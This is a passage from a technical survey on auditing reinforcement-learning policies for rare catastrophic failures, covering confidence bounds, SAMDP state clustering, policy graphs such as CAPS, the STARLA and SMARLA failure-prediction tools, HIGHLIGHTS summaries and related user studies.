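The formula also requires the auditor to fix the number of runs in advance. An auditor who watches the estimate and stops once it settles is likely to stop before a heavily weighted failure appears. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) therefore requires bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so that the auditor can stop at any time. The paper proves that, with these bounds, a badly chosen test distribution widens the interval but can't invalidate it. Its benchmarks didn't use importance sampling, so it didn't measure how wide the intervals would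 be with it.

Their own tool needs fewer samples because it first proves parts of the input space safe. In one example, a solver proves that a program is safe on 99.43% of its inputs, so the tool samples only from the rest, where each run is 176 times as informative. If an auditor could prove a policy safe from 99% of its starts, 5,000 clean runs from the remaining 1% would bound the overall failure rate at 0.6 in 100,000. Random testing across all starts would need about 500,000 clean runs for the same bound.

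## What does a semi-aggregated Markov decision process show about a policy?

The methods described so far let an auditor collect failures and estimate how often they occur. But a list of failures doesn't show what the policy does in the rest of its runs, and a recording of a single run may contain thousands of states. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) proposed compressing many recordings into a graph small enough to read, which they call a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). The graph has about 20 clusters of states, with arrows for the agent's usual moves between them. They designed it to understand what agents had learned, not to find rare catastrophic states.

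### Grouping states and grouping actions

The SAMDP combines two older ways of simplifying a Markov decision process. A semi-Markov decision process keeps all the states but replaces single actions with skills that last several steps, such as "take the next bend". Its formal definition of a skill has three parts: the states where the agent can start it, the rule for choosing actions during it, and the probability of stopping in each state. The reward for a skill that lasts k steps is

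R = E[rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹·rₜ₊ₖ],

where E means the average over chance events. This makes a run much shorter to describe, but there are as many states as before, and the auditor has to know the agent's skills already.

An aggregated Markov decision process replaces states with clusters of states and keeps the individual actions. It has few states, but a run still consists of thousands of small steps. In a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), the clusters also define the skills. A skill is whatever the agent does between entering one cluster and entering the next, so the auditor doesn't need a list of skills in advance.

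Zahavy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small maze, where an agent walks to a ball and then returns to its starting point. The state is (x, y, b), where x and y give the position and b is 1 once the agent has reached the ball. The routes to and from the ball overlap. If an auditor groups states by position alone, a cluster on the shared route contains states from both the outward and return journeys. Half of the recorded moves out of the cluster lead towards the ball and half away from it, so the agent seems to wander at random, although it is always heading for either the ball or its starting point. The cluster also isn't Markovian, because the next cluster depends on b, which the grouping discards.

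The researchers solved this by changing the coordinates before grouping:

- (x, y) stays as it is if b = 0
- (x, y) becomes (2L − x, y) if b = 1

If the maze's width L is 10, the cell (3, 4) stays at (3, 4) on the way out and moves to (17, 4) on the way back. This puts the outward and return journeys side by side, so clusters in the new coordinates no longer mix them, and the graph shows one clear route out and back.

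This worked because the researchers knew that b mattered. Nobody has a full list of what matters in a video game, let alone in driving. For their Atari games, Zahavy and colleagues therefore used the trained network's activations, expecting the network to have learned to separate states that require different behaviour. If the network hasn't learned a distinction, such as that between a wet bend and a dry one, the clusters probably won't reflect it either.

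### From 120,000 game states to about 20 clusters

The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). Such a network receives the last few screen images and estimates the Q-value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, give the fullest account of the settings. To build an SAMDP for a game, they:

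1. let the trained agent play, with 5% random exploration, and recorded 120,000 states in order, each with the network's value estimates and the 512 activations of its last hidden layer
2. reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with a method called t-SNE, which draws a flat map with similar states close together
3. described each state by its two map coordinates and its estimated value
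4. grouped the states into clusters
5. counted the agent's moves between clusters
6. repeated the clustering with different settings and chose the best model.

To draw the map, t-SNE first calculates how strongly each state i counts every other state j as a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²).

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two sets of activations. The method sets σᵢ so that every state has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, 30 in this case. It then moves the points until the neighbour relations on the map match those between the activations as closely as possible.

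t-SNE maps often show separate islands of points, which are easy to cluster but can mislead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of t-SNE's similarity formula by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. With a large enough C, all the distances become nearly equal and the data have almost no clusters, but the map still shows the same islands. Zahavy and colleagues' maps therefore can't show how sharply an agent's behaviour divides into separate modes.

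Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, however unusual that point is. They tested this on a financial dataset of 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent. Principal component analysis kept most of the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary ones. t-SNE may likewise place a strange game state among familiar ones.

For step 4, the researchers adapted K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with K cluster centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats. It ignores the order of the states, so it can produce clusters that the agent keeps entering and leaving. The adapted version also looks at the w states before and after each state xₜ, and assigns xₜ to the cluster i with the smallest

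Σₛ ‖xₛ − μᵢ‖², for s from t − w to t + w,

where μᵢ is the centre of cluster i. This sum equals (2w + 1) times the squared distance from μᵢ to the average of the window, plus a term that is the same for every cluster. The method therefore assigns each state according to a moving average of the run.

Suppose two clusters have centres at 0 and 10 on a line, and the agent passes through 1, 1, 7, 1 and 1. Ordinary K-means puts the 7 in the second cluster, so the graph shows two moves, one there and one back. With w = 2, the 7 is averaged with the two states on each side of it, which gives 2.2, so it stays in the first cluster and the graph shows no move. This removes many spurious moves between clusters, but it also hides any brief visit to another cluster that mattered.

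### Skills, durations and values

In an SAMDP, a skill σᵢⱼ = ⟨cᵢ, πᵢⱼ, cⱼ⟩ takes the agent from cluster cᵢ to cluster cⱼ, and πᵢⱼ is whatever the agent does on the way. The recordings supply three numbers for each skill:

- Pᵢⱼ, the share of departures from cluster i that lead to cluster j
- kᵢⱼ, the average number of steps between entering cluster i and leaving it for cluster j
- Rᵢⱼ, the average discounted reward collected during those steps.

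The researchers ignored very short visits to a cluster and removed transitions with a probability below 0.1, so the graph leaves out rare moves, including any that lead to failure. As Baram and colleagues acknowledge, a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP) also shows where a skill starts and ends but not much about how the agent carries it out.

If the game and the policy were deterministic and every cluster contained only one kind of situation, the agent would always leave a cluster the same way. Real clusters have several exits, partly because of random exploration. If 5% of actions are random, a skill that lasts 20 steps has a 64% chance of including at least one. A cluster may also mix situations that lead to different places, like the outward and return journeys in the maze.

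Baram and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, which holds for their Atari games. In a random environment, the exit the agent takes could also depend on chance. Suppose 30% of the arrows out of a "sharp bend" cluster lead to "off the road". The graph can't show whether the driver chose badly or the road was icy, so an auditor would still need the kind of fault analysis that Jain and colleagues use.

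The value of a cluster is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after entering it. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which adds the reward for the next skill to the discounted value of the cluster where that skill ends:

vᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (Rᵢⱼ + γ^(kᵢⱼ) · vⱼ).

If r lists the average reward for leaving each cluster and M is the matrix with entries γ^(kᵢⱼ) · Pᵢⱼ, this becomes v = r + Mv, so

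v = (I − M)⁻¹ r.

Zahavy and colleagues print v = (I + γᵏP)⁻¹ r. The plus sign also appears in Baram and colleagues' paper and in a related workshop paper, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016).

A small example shows that the sign matters. Suppose the agent alternates between cluster A, which it leaves after 20 steps with a reward of 5, and cluster B, which it leaves after 40 steps with a reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, the minus sign gives values of 29.1 for A and 29.5 for B. The plus sign gives −7.0 for A and 14.7 for B, although the agent never receives a negative reward. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because values calculated with it probably wouldn't match the network's estimates as closely as the papers report. Anyone rebuilding the method from the papers should therefore use the minus sign.

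### Choosing one model from 77

Zahavy and colleagues tried every number of clusters K from 15 to 25 and every window size w from 1 to 7, which gives 77 combinations. They found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. They scored each model on four criteria, and a lower score is better on all of them:

- Value error, ‖v − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v‖, measures how far the model's cluster values differ from the agent's. The true values v are unknown, so the researchers averaged the network's value estimates within each cluster.
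- Inertia, Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖², is the total squared distance from each state to its nearest cluster centre. It is low if the states within each cluster are alike.
- Entropy, −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, measures how unpredictable the exits are, with each cluster weighted by its number of states |Cᵢ|. A cluster with a single exit adds nothing, while one with two equally likely exits adds 0.69 per state.
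- The intensity factor compares moves between clusters with moves inside them. It is low if the agent stays in each cluster for a long time.

(Baram and colleagues define the intensity factor the other way round, as the share of moves that stay inside a cluster, so in their paper a higher score is better.)

The researchers ranked all the models on each of the four criteria, then compared the top p models from each ranking, increasing p from 1 until the same model appeared in all four lists. This selects the model whose worst rank is best. For example, a model ranked 4th, 9th, 2nd and 6th would beat one ranked first on three criteria and 20th on the other.

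The criteria conflict. In Breakout, a small window gave compact clusters with complicated transitions. With a large window, the agent stayed in each cluster longer, but the states within it were less alike. The chosen model is therefore a compromise, and another reasonable way of combining the criteria could produce a different graph of the same policy.

As a check, the researchers built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model. This shows that the chosen clusters capture some structure in the agent's behaviour. This is a weak test, though, because random clusters mix unrelated states from all over the game, and almost any sensible grouping should beat them.

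They also calculated the model's best exit from each cluster, the j with the highest Rᵢⱼ + γ^(kᵢⱼ) · vⱼ. In most clusters, runs in which the agent took this exit more often earned more reward. These exits also resembled the moves in the highest-scoring runs more than those in the lowest-scoring ones. So the SAMDP contains useful information about which routes through a game usually earn more reward.

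None of these checks measures how well the model represents failures. If crashes are too rare to appear in the recordings, the model's values and the network's estimates can agree closely and both be too high. The later paper *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups states by space, time and value. It comes closer to what an auditor needs because it uses the model checker PRISM to compare the probabilities of specific events in the abstract model and the real one.

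### What the maps of three games showed

Zahavy and colleagues studied the t-SNE maps by hand. They coloured the points by features such as the position of the ball or the oxygen left, and clicked on individual points to see the game image. They also used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the network's value estimate. They then compared some of these findings with the automatically built SAMDPs.

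In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces above it, where it destroys many bricks and can't fall past the paddle. The manual map showed that the agent had learned this strategy. Once the agent entered a group of three clusters, it stayed there until it opened a tunnel on the left. It then moved to other clusters, in which the ball bounced above or below the bricks. The SAMDP recovered most of this structure automatically.

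One cluster on the manual map came from a bug in the emulator, the program that runs old games on a modern computer. The bug sometimes lets the ball pass through a tunnel the agent has not finished digging. The network grouped these states separately and gave them values as high as those of the other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the network represents how the game behaves and not only what the screen looks like.

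The cluster is encouraging for auditors because it shows that a map can reveal a situation nobody thought to look for. But this bug produced enough states to form a visible group, and a person had to work out what those states had in common. Their high values also point to a risk in any policy trained in a simulator. If a robot learns that a simulator bug leads to high reward, it may try to reach the same situation in the real world, where the bug doesn't exist.

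The map of Breakout also showed an ordinary weakness. When only a few bricks remained, the agent got stuck returning to the same states, keeping the ball in play but bouncing it in a fixed pattern that hit no bricks.

The SAMDP graphs were easiest to read where the agent had one clear task. Each cluster's label is the average of its game images. In the Breakout graph by Ben Zrihem and colleagues, the cluster where the agent digs the tunnel has one main exit and a clear average image. Two clusters with more exits have confusing average images, and it is hard to tell what the agent is doing in them. An auditor would probably want to examine such clusters first, since they may mix several kinds of situation, but they are the hardest to interpret from the graph.

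In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing without a diver costs a life, and surfacing with six earns a bonus. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The manual map helps explain the gap. States on the map were divided mainly by whether oxygen was high or low and whether a diver was on board, but the estimated values were no higher with a diver than in similar states without one. The agent never held more than two divers and never explored the bottom of the screen. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which comes immediately for shooting an enemy but only after a long delay for rescuing divers. Training also capped each reward at 1 point, which removed most of the bonus for rescuing six.

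Zahavy and colleagues also published saliency maps of three Seaquest frames. They write that in one, the agent notices a diver but has "misunderstood" it as an enemy and is shooting at it. In another, the agent notices both a diver and an enemy, and in the third it misses the diver.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, quote the claim about the misunderstood diver as one that seems impossible to test, because it is unclear what would show that a network had not misunderstood something. They surveyed 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps, and found that only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. A tester could test the claim about divers by editing the game to replace the diver with an enemy in some runs and with empty water in others. If the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies, and much less often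 at empty water, it treats divers as targets.

Atrey and colleagues ran tests of this kind on another Breakout agent and found that it had not learned a general rule about tunnels. Its saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on the direction.

Zahavy and colleagues base their tunnel finding on the order of the recorded states, which is better evidence than highlighted pixels. The order shows that their agent stays in the digging clusters until it has opened a tunnel on the left. A tester would have to block the left side to find out what the agent would do in that case, because the recorded states don't show it.

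In Pacman, the player collects items in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The map showed that the agent collected the four bonus items in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right and top left. One cluster contained states in which it hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner. The SAMDP had few transitions between clusters, as expected of an agent that follows a routine and spends long periods in one part of the maze. The map also showed an effect of capping rewards. The network gave lower values to states in which a bonus box worth 100 points was visible.

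Zahavy and colleagues found two other problems that could make an agent fail in unfamiliar states. The network gave wrong values to the first states of a game, which the training method fills with blank images because there are no earlier frames. The saliency maps also suggested that the network relied on the displayed score. This might explain why leading Breakout agents at the time scored around 450 of the 896 possible points, since the second screen of bricks differs from the first only in the score. They proposed training an agent without the score to check this.

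Atrey and colleagues tested how the displayed score influences an agent in Amidar, another maze game. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the agent performed worse, although the saliency maps hardly changed. So an agent can depend on a detail that a human player would ignore, and a saliency map may not show how much the detail matters.

### The eject button

An SAMDP can also serve as an alarm while the agent is running. Zahavy and colleagues tested this with what they call an eject button:

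1. They recorded 160 runs of an agent and built an SAMDP from 100 of them.
2. They took the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring of these 100 runs and calculated separate transition probabilities for each group, T⁺ for the good runs and T⁻ for the bad ones.
3. They followed each of the other 60 runs by mapping every new state to its nearest cluster.
4. They stopped a run as soon as its transitions so far were more likely under T⁻ than under T⁺.

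Suppose the agent makes a move that has a probability of 0.6 in good runs and 0.3 in bad ones, so it is twice as likely in a good run. Its next move has a probability of 0.1 in good runs and 0.4 in bad ones, so it is four times as likely in a bad run. Together the two moves are twice as likely in a bad run, so the button stops the run.

The researchers compared the average score of all 60 test runs with the average of the runs that they did not stop:

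| Game | All 60 runs | Runs not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The second average is higher because Baram and colleagues left the stopped runs out of it. No agent played better, although the paper presents these figures as a performance improvement. The button is meant to let a human operator or another program take over from the agent, but neither did in the experiment. The result does show that the transitions contain some information about how a run will end, since stopping runs at random would not be expected to raise the average.

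An auditor would need to know how many runs the alarm stopped to judge how good it was. The papers don't report this, but the scores imply a minimum. The 60 Breakout runs scored a total of about 17,580 points. If the runs that weren't stopped averaged 400 points, there were no more than 44 of them, because Breakout scores can't be negative. The alarm must therefore have stopped at least 16 runs, or more than a quarter. The same calculation gives at least 11 in Seaquest and 3 in Pacman.

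The true numbers could be much higher, and the meaning of the result depends on them. If the button stopped 20 Breakout runs, those runs would have averaged 79 points, so it would have stopped very poor games. If it stopped 30, they would have averaged 186, and it would probably have stopped many decent games too. A more sensitive alarm can raise the average of the remaining runs further by stopping all but the best.

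The papers also don't report how early the alarm went off. An alarm just after the agent has missed the ball would still remove a bad run from the average, but it would come too late for anyone to prevent the miss. The relevant measure is the time between the alarm and the last state in which a better policy could still avoid the failure.

The button also targets low scores, which are common, rather than catastrophes. A set of 100 training runs will almost never contain a failure as rare as those of Uesato and colleagues' humanoids, so T⁻ would describe only mediocre runs. If a catastrophe ended an otherwise excellent run, the run's total score might still place it among the good ones. A dangerous transition that never appeared in the training runs has zero probability in both T⁺ and T⁻, so comparing them can't show that it is dangerous.

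An auditor could instead calculate T⁻ from catastrophic failures found by a failure predictor or an adversarial search. The alarm would then compare each new run with known routes to catastrophic failure, and the auditor could measure how many failures it catches, how many harmless runs it stops and how much time it leaves to intervene. The alarm would still detect only routes similar to those already found, and only if the clusters separate these routes from ordinary behaviour.

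## What do other state groupings and summaries reveal?

An SAMDP clusters states mainly by the similarity of the network's activations for them. Other methods group states in which the agent takes the same action or assigns the same Q-values. The grouping method affects which mistakes an auditor can find, because a summary can't show differences between states it groups together. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that readers of such a summary only need to understand how it measures similarity and how it describes the policy.

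### Same action, same values or same consequences

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe three exact kinds of state abstraction. Each puts states s₁ and s₂ in one group under a different condition:

- Same best action: π*(s₁) = π*(s₂), where π* is the best possible policy.
- Same Q-values: Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q* gives the Q-values under that policy.
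- Same rewards and transitions: for every action, both states give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of states.

Suppose that in each of three states, a car can either hold its speed or brake. The car gets 100 points for reaching open road, 78 for reaching slow traffic and −1,000 for crashing, with no other rewards and no discounting. Braking has the same result in states A and B.

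| State | Result of holding speed | Q-value of holding speed | Q-value of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | slow traffic | 78 | 70 |
| B | open road (98%) or a crash (2%) | 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78 | 70 |
| C | open road | 100 | 90 |

Holding speed is best in all three states, so the first abstraction puts them all in one group. The second separates C but keeps A and B together, even though one of them carries a 2% risk of a crash and the other carries none. It can miss this difference because a Q-value is an average, and a small chance of a crash can lower it by the same amount as a traffic jam. Only the third abstraction separates A from B.

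The third abstraction requires the true transition probabilities, which an auditor rarely has. The best policy is usually unknown too, so practical methods use the trained agent's own actions and value estimates. They also group states that are only roughly alike, since exact matches are rare when positions and speeds vary continuously.

### Graphs built from actions and values

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the first two ideas in what they call an abstract policy graph. They describe each state by yes-or-no features, such as whether the road is wet, and first group the states by the agent's action. They then split the groups further wherever a feature strongly affects the agent's value estimate. The importance of feature f in a group is

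I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. The method splits the group with the largest importance, ignoring the sign, and repeats until no importance exceeds a threshold. Finally, it counts how often the agent moves from each group to each other one.

If wet states are worth 60 points on average, dry states are worth 90, and half the group is wet, the importance is 30 × 0.5 = 15. If only one state in 10,000 is wet, the importance falls to 0.3. A feature that lowers the value by 500 points in one state in a million has an importance of only 0.5. With a threshold of 1, which Topin and Veloso used in their experiments, the graph would show neither of these rare features.

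The method works well for routine behaviour. Topin and Veloso tested it on a simulated manufacturing task where the agent must make parts in the right order. Some versions had 32 states and others more than a billion, but the graph grew more slowly than the number of parts. With examples of only 10% of the states, the graph was right more than 93% of the time about whether a feature mattered. Each group also has an exact description, such as "parts 2 and 3 are in stock", which a person can compare with the rules of the task.

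These graphs have no labels in ordinary language. CAPS, which Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) presented in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, adds them. It records at most 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups them with a decision tree. The tree learns to tell the recorded states from artificial ones scattered evenly over the whole range, so its branches close in on the regions where real states are dense. Cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives more or fewer clusters. CAPS chooses the level with the smallest total of

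value error + average entropy of the actions + λ × number of clusters.

The first term measures how well the graph reproduces the agent's value estimates. The second is low if the agent nearly always takes the same action within a cluster, and λ sets the penalty for a large graph.

CAPS labels clusters using simple statements about the task that a user writes, such as "the car is moving fast". A cluster's label includes each statement that holds for a large enough share of its states. An earlier method included only statements that held for every state, so a single odd state could leave a cluster with no label. CAPS's rule gives readable labels, but an auditor looking for rare catastrophic states would also want to see the odd state.

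Liu and colleagues measured the graphs' fidelity, the share of steps on which the agent takes the action the graph predicts. In five small tasks, CAPS did about as well as or better than the graphs of Topin and Veloso and of Zahavy and colleagues, except in one task where Topin and Veloso's graph was more accurate. But fidelity counts every step equally, so a wrong prediction in a state the agent almost never reaches hardly changes it. The 500 recorded steps would also cover only half of one clean episode on the track in the first example.

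*ATA* (abstract-train-abstract, 2025) changes the agent as well as the graph. It uses abstraction during training to make the clusters larger, then groups states so that the agent takes the same action throughout each cluster. This raised fidelity by up to 26.63% over the best earlier method, while the agents still earned competitive rewards. A developer could use this method to train a policy that is easier to inspect, but an auditor of a finished policy would have to retrain it first, and the retrained policy might fail in different states.

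### Clusters that form inside the network

The clusters in these graphs come from actions, values and recorded features. A network also groups information internally, but these groups can be hard to interpret. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes earlier work by Koul and colleagues, who converted a network with memory into a small finite-state machine. The machine showed, for example, that the policy contained certain cycles, but it was hard to tell what the machine's states meant.

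*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) trains the network to produce its own clusters. A small added module compresses the network's internal description of each game image to two coordinates and is trained to keep similar images close together. The module also learns eight cluster centres and assigns each image to the nearest one. The agent receives the cluster number as an extra input. In four games whose levels change between episodes, the agent scored about as well as one without the module.

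The resulting map is much more stable than the t-SNE maps that Zahavy and colleagues used for their clusters. When Zhang and colleagues halved the number of states or changed the random seed, the t-SNE map changed drastically, but each state kept its place on the new map. An auditor could therefore use the new map to compare different sets of recordings.

In Ninja, one of their games, a cluster exposed a mistake. The agent jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right, and this cluster contains its final approach. The researchers noticed that the agent entered the cluster when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not it could see the mushroom. In one episode the wall appeared without a mushroom, and the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time. It had learned to use the wall as its cue because the wall and the mushroom usually appear together.

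This failure was harmless, but a car that recognises a junction by a nearby building could make a similar mistake. The clusters were useful because they showed which situations the agent treated as the same. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that the clusters become chaotic when a policy is far from optimal. The clusters may therefore be hardest to read for the policies that most need an audit.

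### Predicting failures from buckets of Q-values

Zolfagharian and colleagues' testing tool, STARLA, uses groups of states to look for failures directly. It divides each of a state's estimated Q-values by a bucket size d and rounds up, and two states share a bucket only if their results match for every action. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 97.6 for holding speed and 94.2 for braking goes into bucket (98, 95), and so does a state with values of 97.1 and 94.9.

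With buckets, if one state is similar to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is also similar to the third. This isn't always true under the simpler rule that two states are similar if their values differ by less than some limit. With a limit of 0.5, a value of 1.0 would be similar to 1.4, and 1.4 to 1.8, but 1.0 would not be similar to 1.8. But buckets separate some close values that fall on either side of a boundary.

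STARLA represents each run as a list of ones and zeros that records which buckets the agent visited, but not in what order. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to predict failure from these lists. The researchers tested this on two standard tasks. The agent fails in Cart-Pole when the cart runs off the end of its track, and in Mountain Car when the car leaves over the wrong hill.

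Bucket size had a large effect on prediction accuracy. In Cart-Pole, the smallest size produced 195,073 buckets and 63% accuracy, slightly worse than calling every run safe. Accuracy was 97% with d = 1, which produced 1,035 buckets, but fell to 77% with d = 100, which produced four. Buckets that are too small rarely recur across runs, while very large ones mix safe and dangerous states.

The predictor then guides a genetic search:

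1. Start with runs from random conditions.
2. Favour runs with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure or little difference between the agent's first and second choices of action.
3. Join the beginning of one run to the end of another at a point where both visit the same bucket.
4. Occasionally alter a state slightly and let the agent continue from there.
5. Repeat for up to ten generations, then try out the resulting runs in the simulator.

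The last step is needed because two states in the same bucket may be physically different, so a joined run may be impossible. If the agent departs from the planned run, STARLA gives it the planned state instead of the real one and checks whether it now takes the planned action. If the agent doesn't, STARLA discards the run.

The table compares STARLA with the same number of random runs. In the first comparison, the tester already has the random runs that start the search. In the second, those runs and the failures in them count towards the totals.

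| | Cart-Pole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Starting runs free: number of runs | 5,441 | 2,948 |
| Failures, random testing | 1,789 | 390 |
| Failures, STARLA | 2,367 | 466 |
| Starting runs counted: number of runs | 6,941 | 4,448 |
| Failures, random testing | 2,291 | 591 |
| Failures, STARLA | 2,861 | 657 |

STARLA found between 11% and 32% more failures than random testing. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor achieved a far larger gain, but STARLA had much less room to improve because random testing already found a failure in one of every three Cart-Pole runs and one of every eight Mountain Car runs. The comparison also somewhat favours STARLA, which sometimes altered the agent's observations while random testing did not. The experiment shows that Q-value buckets can guide a search, but not whether they would help find rare failures.

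The tool's rules may be more useful to a developer than the extra failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate failing runs from safe ones, with a median precision and recall of about 99% in Cart-Pole. One rule predicts failure if a run visits two particular buckets and never visits a third. In the first two, the cart is close to the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans sharply to the right, so the agent has to push the cart off the track to keep the pole up. In the third, the cart is further from the end and the pole leans less, so the agent can still recover. The rule describes the failure clearly, but its first two buckets probably contain states from which the agent can't recover, so a developer would still have to look earlier in the run for the faulty decision.

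### An alarm during operation

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses the same buckets to monitor an agent while it runs. After each step, the monitor updates the list of visited buckets and estimates the probability that the run will end in failure. It raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval reaches 50%. The researchers trained the monitor on 2,200 to 4,000 runs per task, including more than 200 failures for each task, and tested it on 1,000 new runs of each. The highway agent has to drive fast on a three-lane road without hitting another car.

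| | Cart-Pole | Mountain Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 99 | 132 | 59 |
| Failures predicted | 99 | 132 | 40 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average steps from alarm to failure | 105 | 74 | 3 |

These results are more informative than those for Zahavy and colleagues' eject button because they include missed failures, false alarms and the time between alarm and failure. In the first two tasks, the monitor caught every failure many steps before it happened. In the highway task, it missed about a third of the failures, and more than half of its alarms were false. A three-step warning may also be too late, since the experiment didn't test whether another driver could still have avoided the collision.

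The false-alarm rate of about 1.2% in Cart-Pole would be a serious problem for a reliable agent. If an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, a monitor with this rate would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each real failure. Collecting 215 failing runs to train the monitor, the number used for Cart-Pole, would take about 24 million random episodes, so the failures would have to come from a targeted search, as with the eject button.

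The monitor can also encounter a bucket that never appeared in training. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when this happens but chose to ignore such buckets, because there were few of them and the rest of the run was usually enough for a correct prediction. For rare catastrophic states, stopping the agent may be better, because an unfamiliar combination of Q-values could be the only sign that it has entered one.

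### What people learn from critical states

A monitor processes every step, but a person can't watch every run. Some summaries therefore show only critical states, in which the agent's own estimates suggest that the choice of action matters greatly. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, measures importance by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

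It picks the states with the largest gaps and shows short video clips of what happens around them.

When an agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, CAPS measures a state's importance by the entropy of that distribution, which is low when one action has nearly all the probability. CAPS averages the entropy over each cluster and highlights the 10% of clusters with the lowest averages. For agents without such a distribution, Liu and colleagues use the Q-value gap instead. An important state has low entropy but a large gap, so anyone reimplementing the method has to reverse the ranking when using the gap.

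Liu and colleagues recruited 163 paid online workers to test how well people understood the graphs. Each worker saw one image from Mountain Car, and some also saw one of three graphs. Those with a graph first had to find the cluster that matched the image. All the workers then had to predict the agent's next action.

| Graph shown | People | Right cluster | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
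| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstract policy graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

People without a graph did far worse than chance because the car often has to do something that looks wrong, such as rolling away from its goal to gain speed. Seeing the CAPS graph clearly helped. But neither of the other graphs had verbal labels, so the labels may explain much of the difference between CAPS and those graphs.

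In a second study, students could ask CAPS what would happen if the agent acted differently. In Mountain Car, 48% of 44 students became more confident that they understood the agent and 18% became less confident. In a simpler grid task, 29% of 51 students became more confident and 20% became less confident. Nearly all the students could name the agent's failure probability and next action, but the graph showed both. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change in confidence may come from spending time on the task.

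With ATA, people's predictions of the agent's actions became 35.7% more accurate on average. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to rate whether the clips in each cluster showed the same skill and helped them understand the agent, and average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. In the HIGHLIGHTS study, people compared Pac-Man agents of different skill and picked the better one more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with simpler ones.

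These studies show that people can follow an agent's routine, predict its next move or tell a strong player from a weak one, but none asked viewers to find a dangerous flaw. An auditor may have to examine an agent that plays very well and fails once in 110,000 episodes. The discovery of the flaw in Ninja is encouraging, but it came from the researchers who built the clusters. Greater confidence isn't a good measure of success either, since a summary that leaves out the failures could also raise it.

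In 2018, Sandy Huang and colleagues proposed using critical states to build appropriate trust in a policy. Their study came closer to an auditor's question because it found that seeing these states helped people decide whether to deploy a policy and when to take control from it. A fair test for rare failures would give people several strong policies, hide a known failure region in some of them, and count how often viewers find it.

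### When the agent's own values miss the danger

The main objection to critical states is that the agent's estimates determine which states people see. In the example at the start, a car approaches a sharp bend where holding speed is really worth −120 and braking 95, so the true gap is 215 and the bend is very important. But the agent estimates 98 and 95, a gap of 3. On a straight road its estimates might be 100 and 95, a gap of 5. Overestimating the value of holding speed makes the bend dangerous and also makes it look unimportant, so HIGHLIGHTS would rank the harmless road above it.

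Entropy doesn't solve this. If the agent holds its speed with 99% probability in both places, the two have the same low entropy. The bend might then appear in the summary, but so would every stretch of road where the agent is equally certain.

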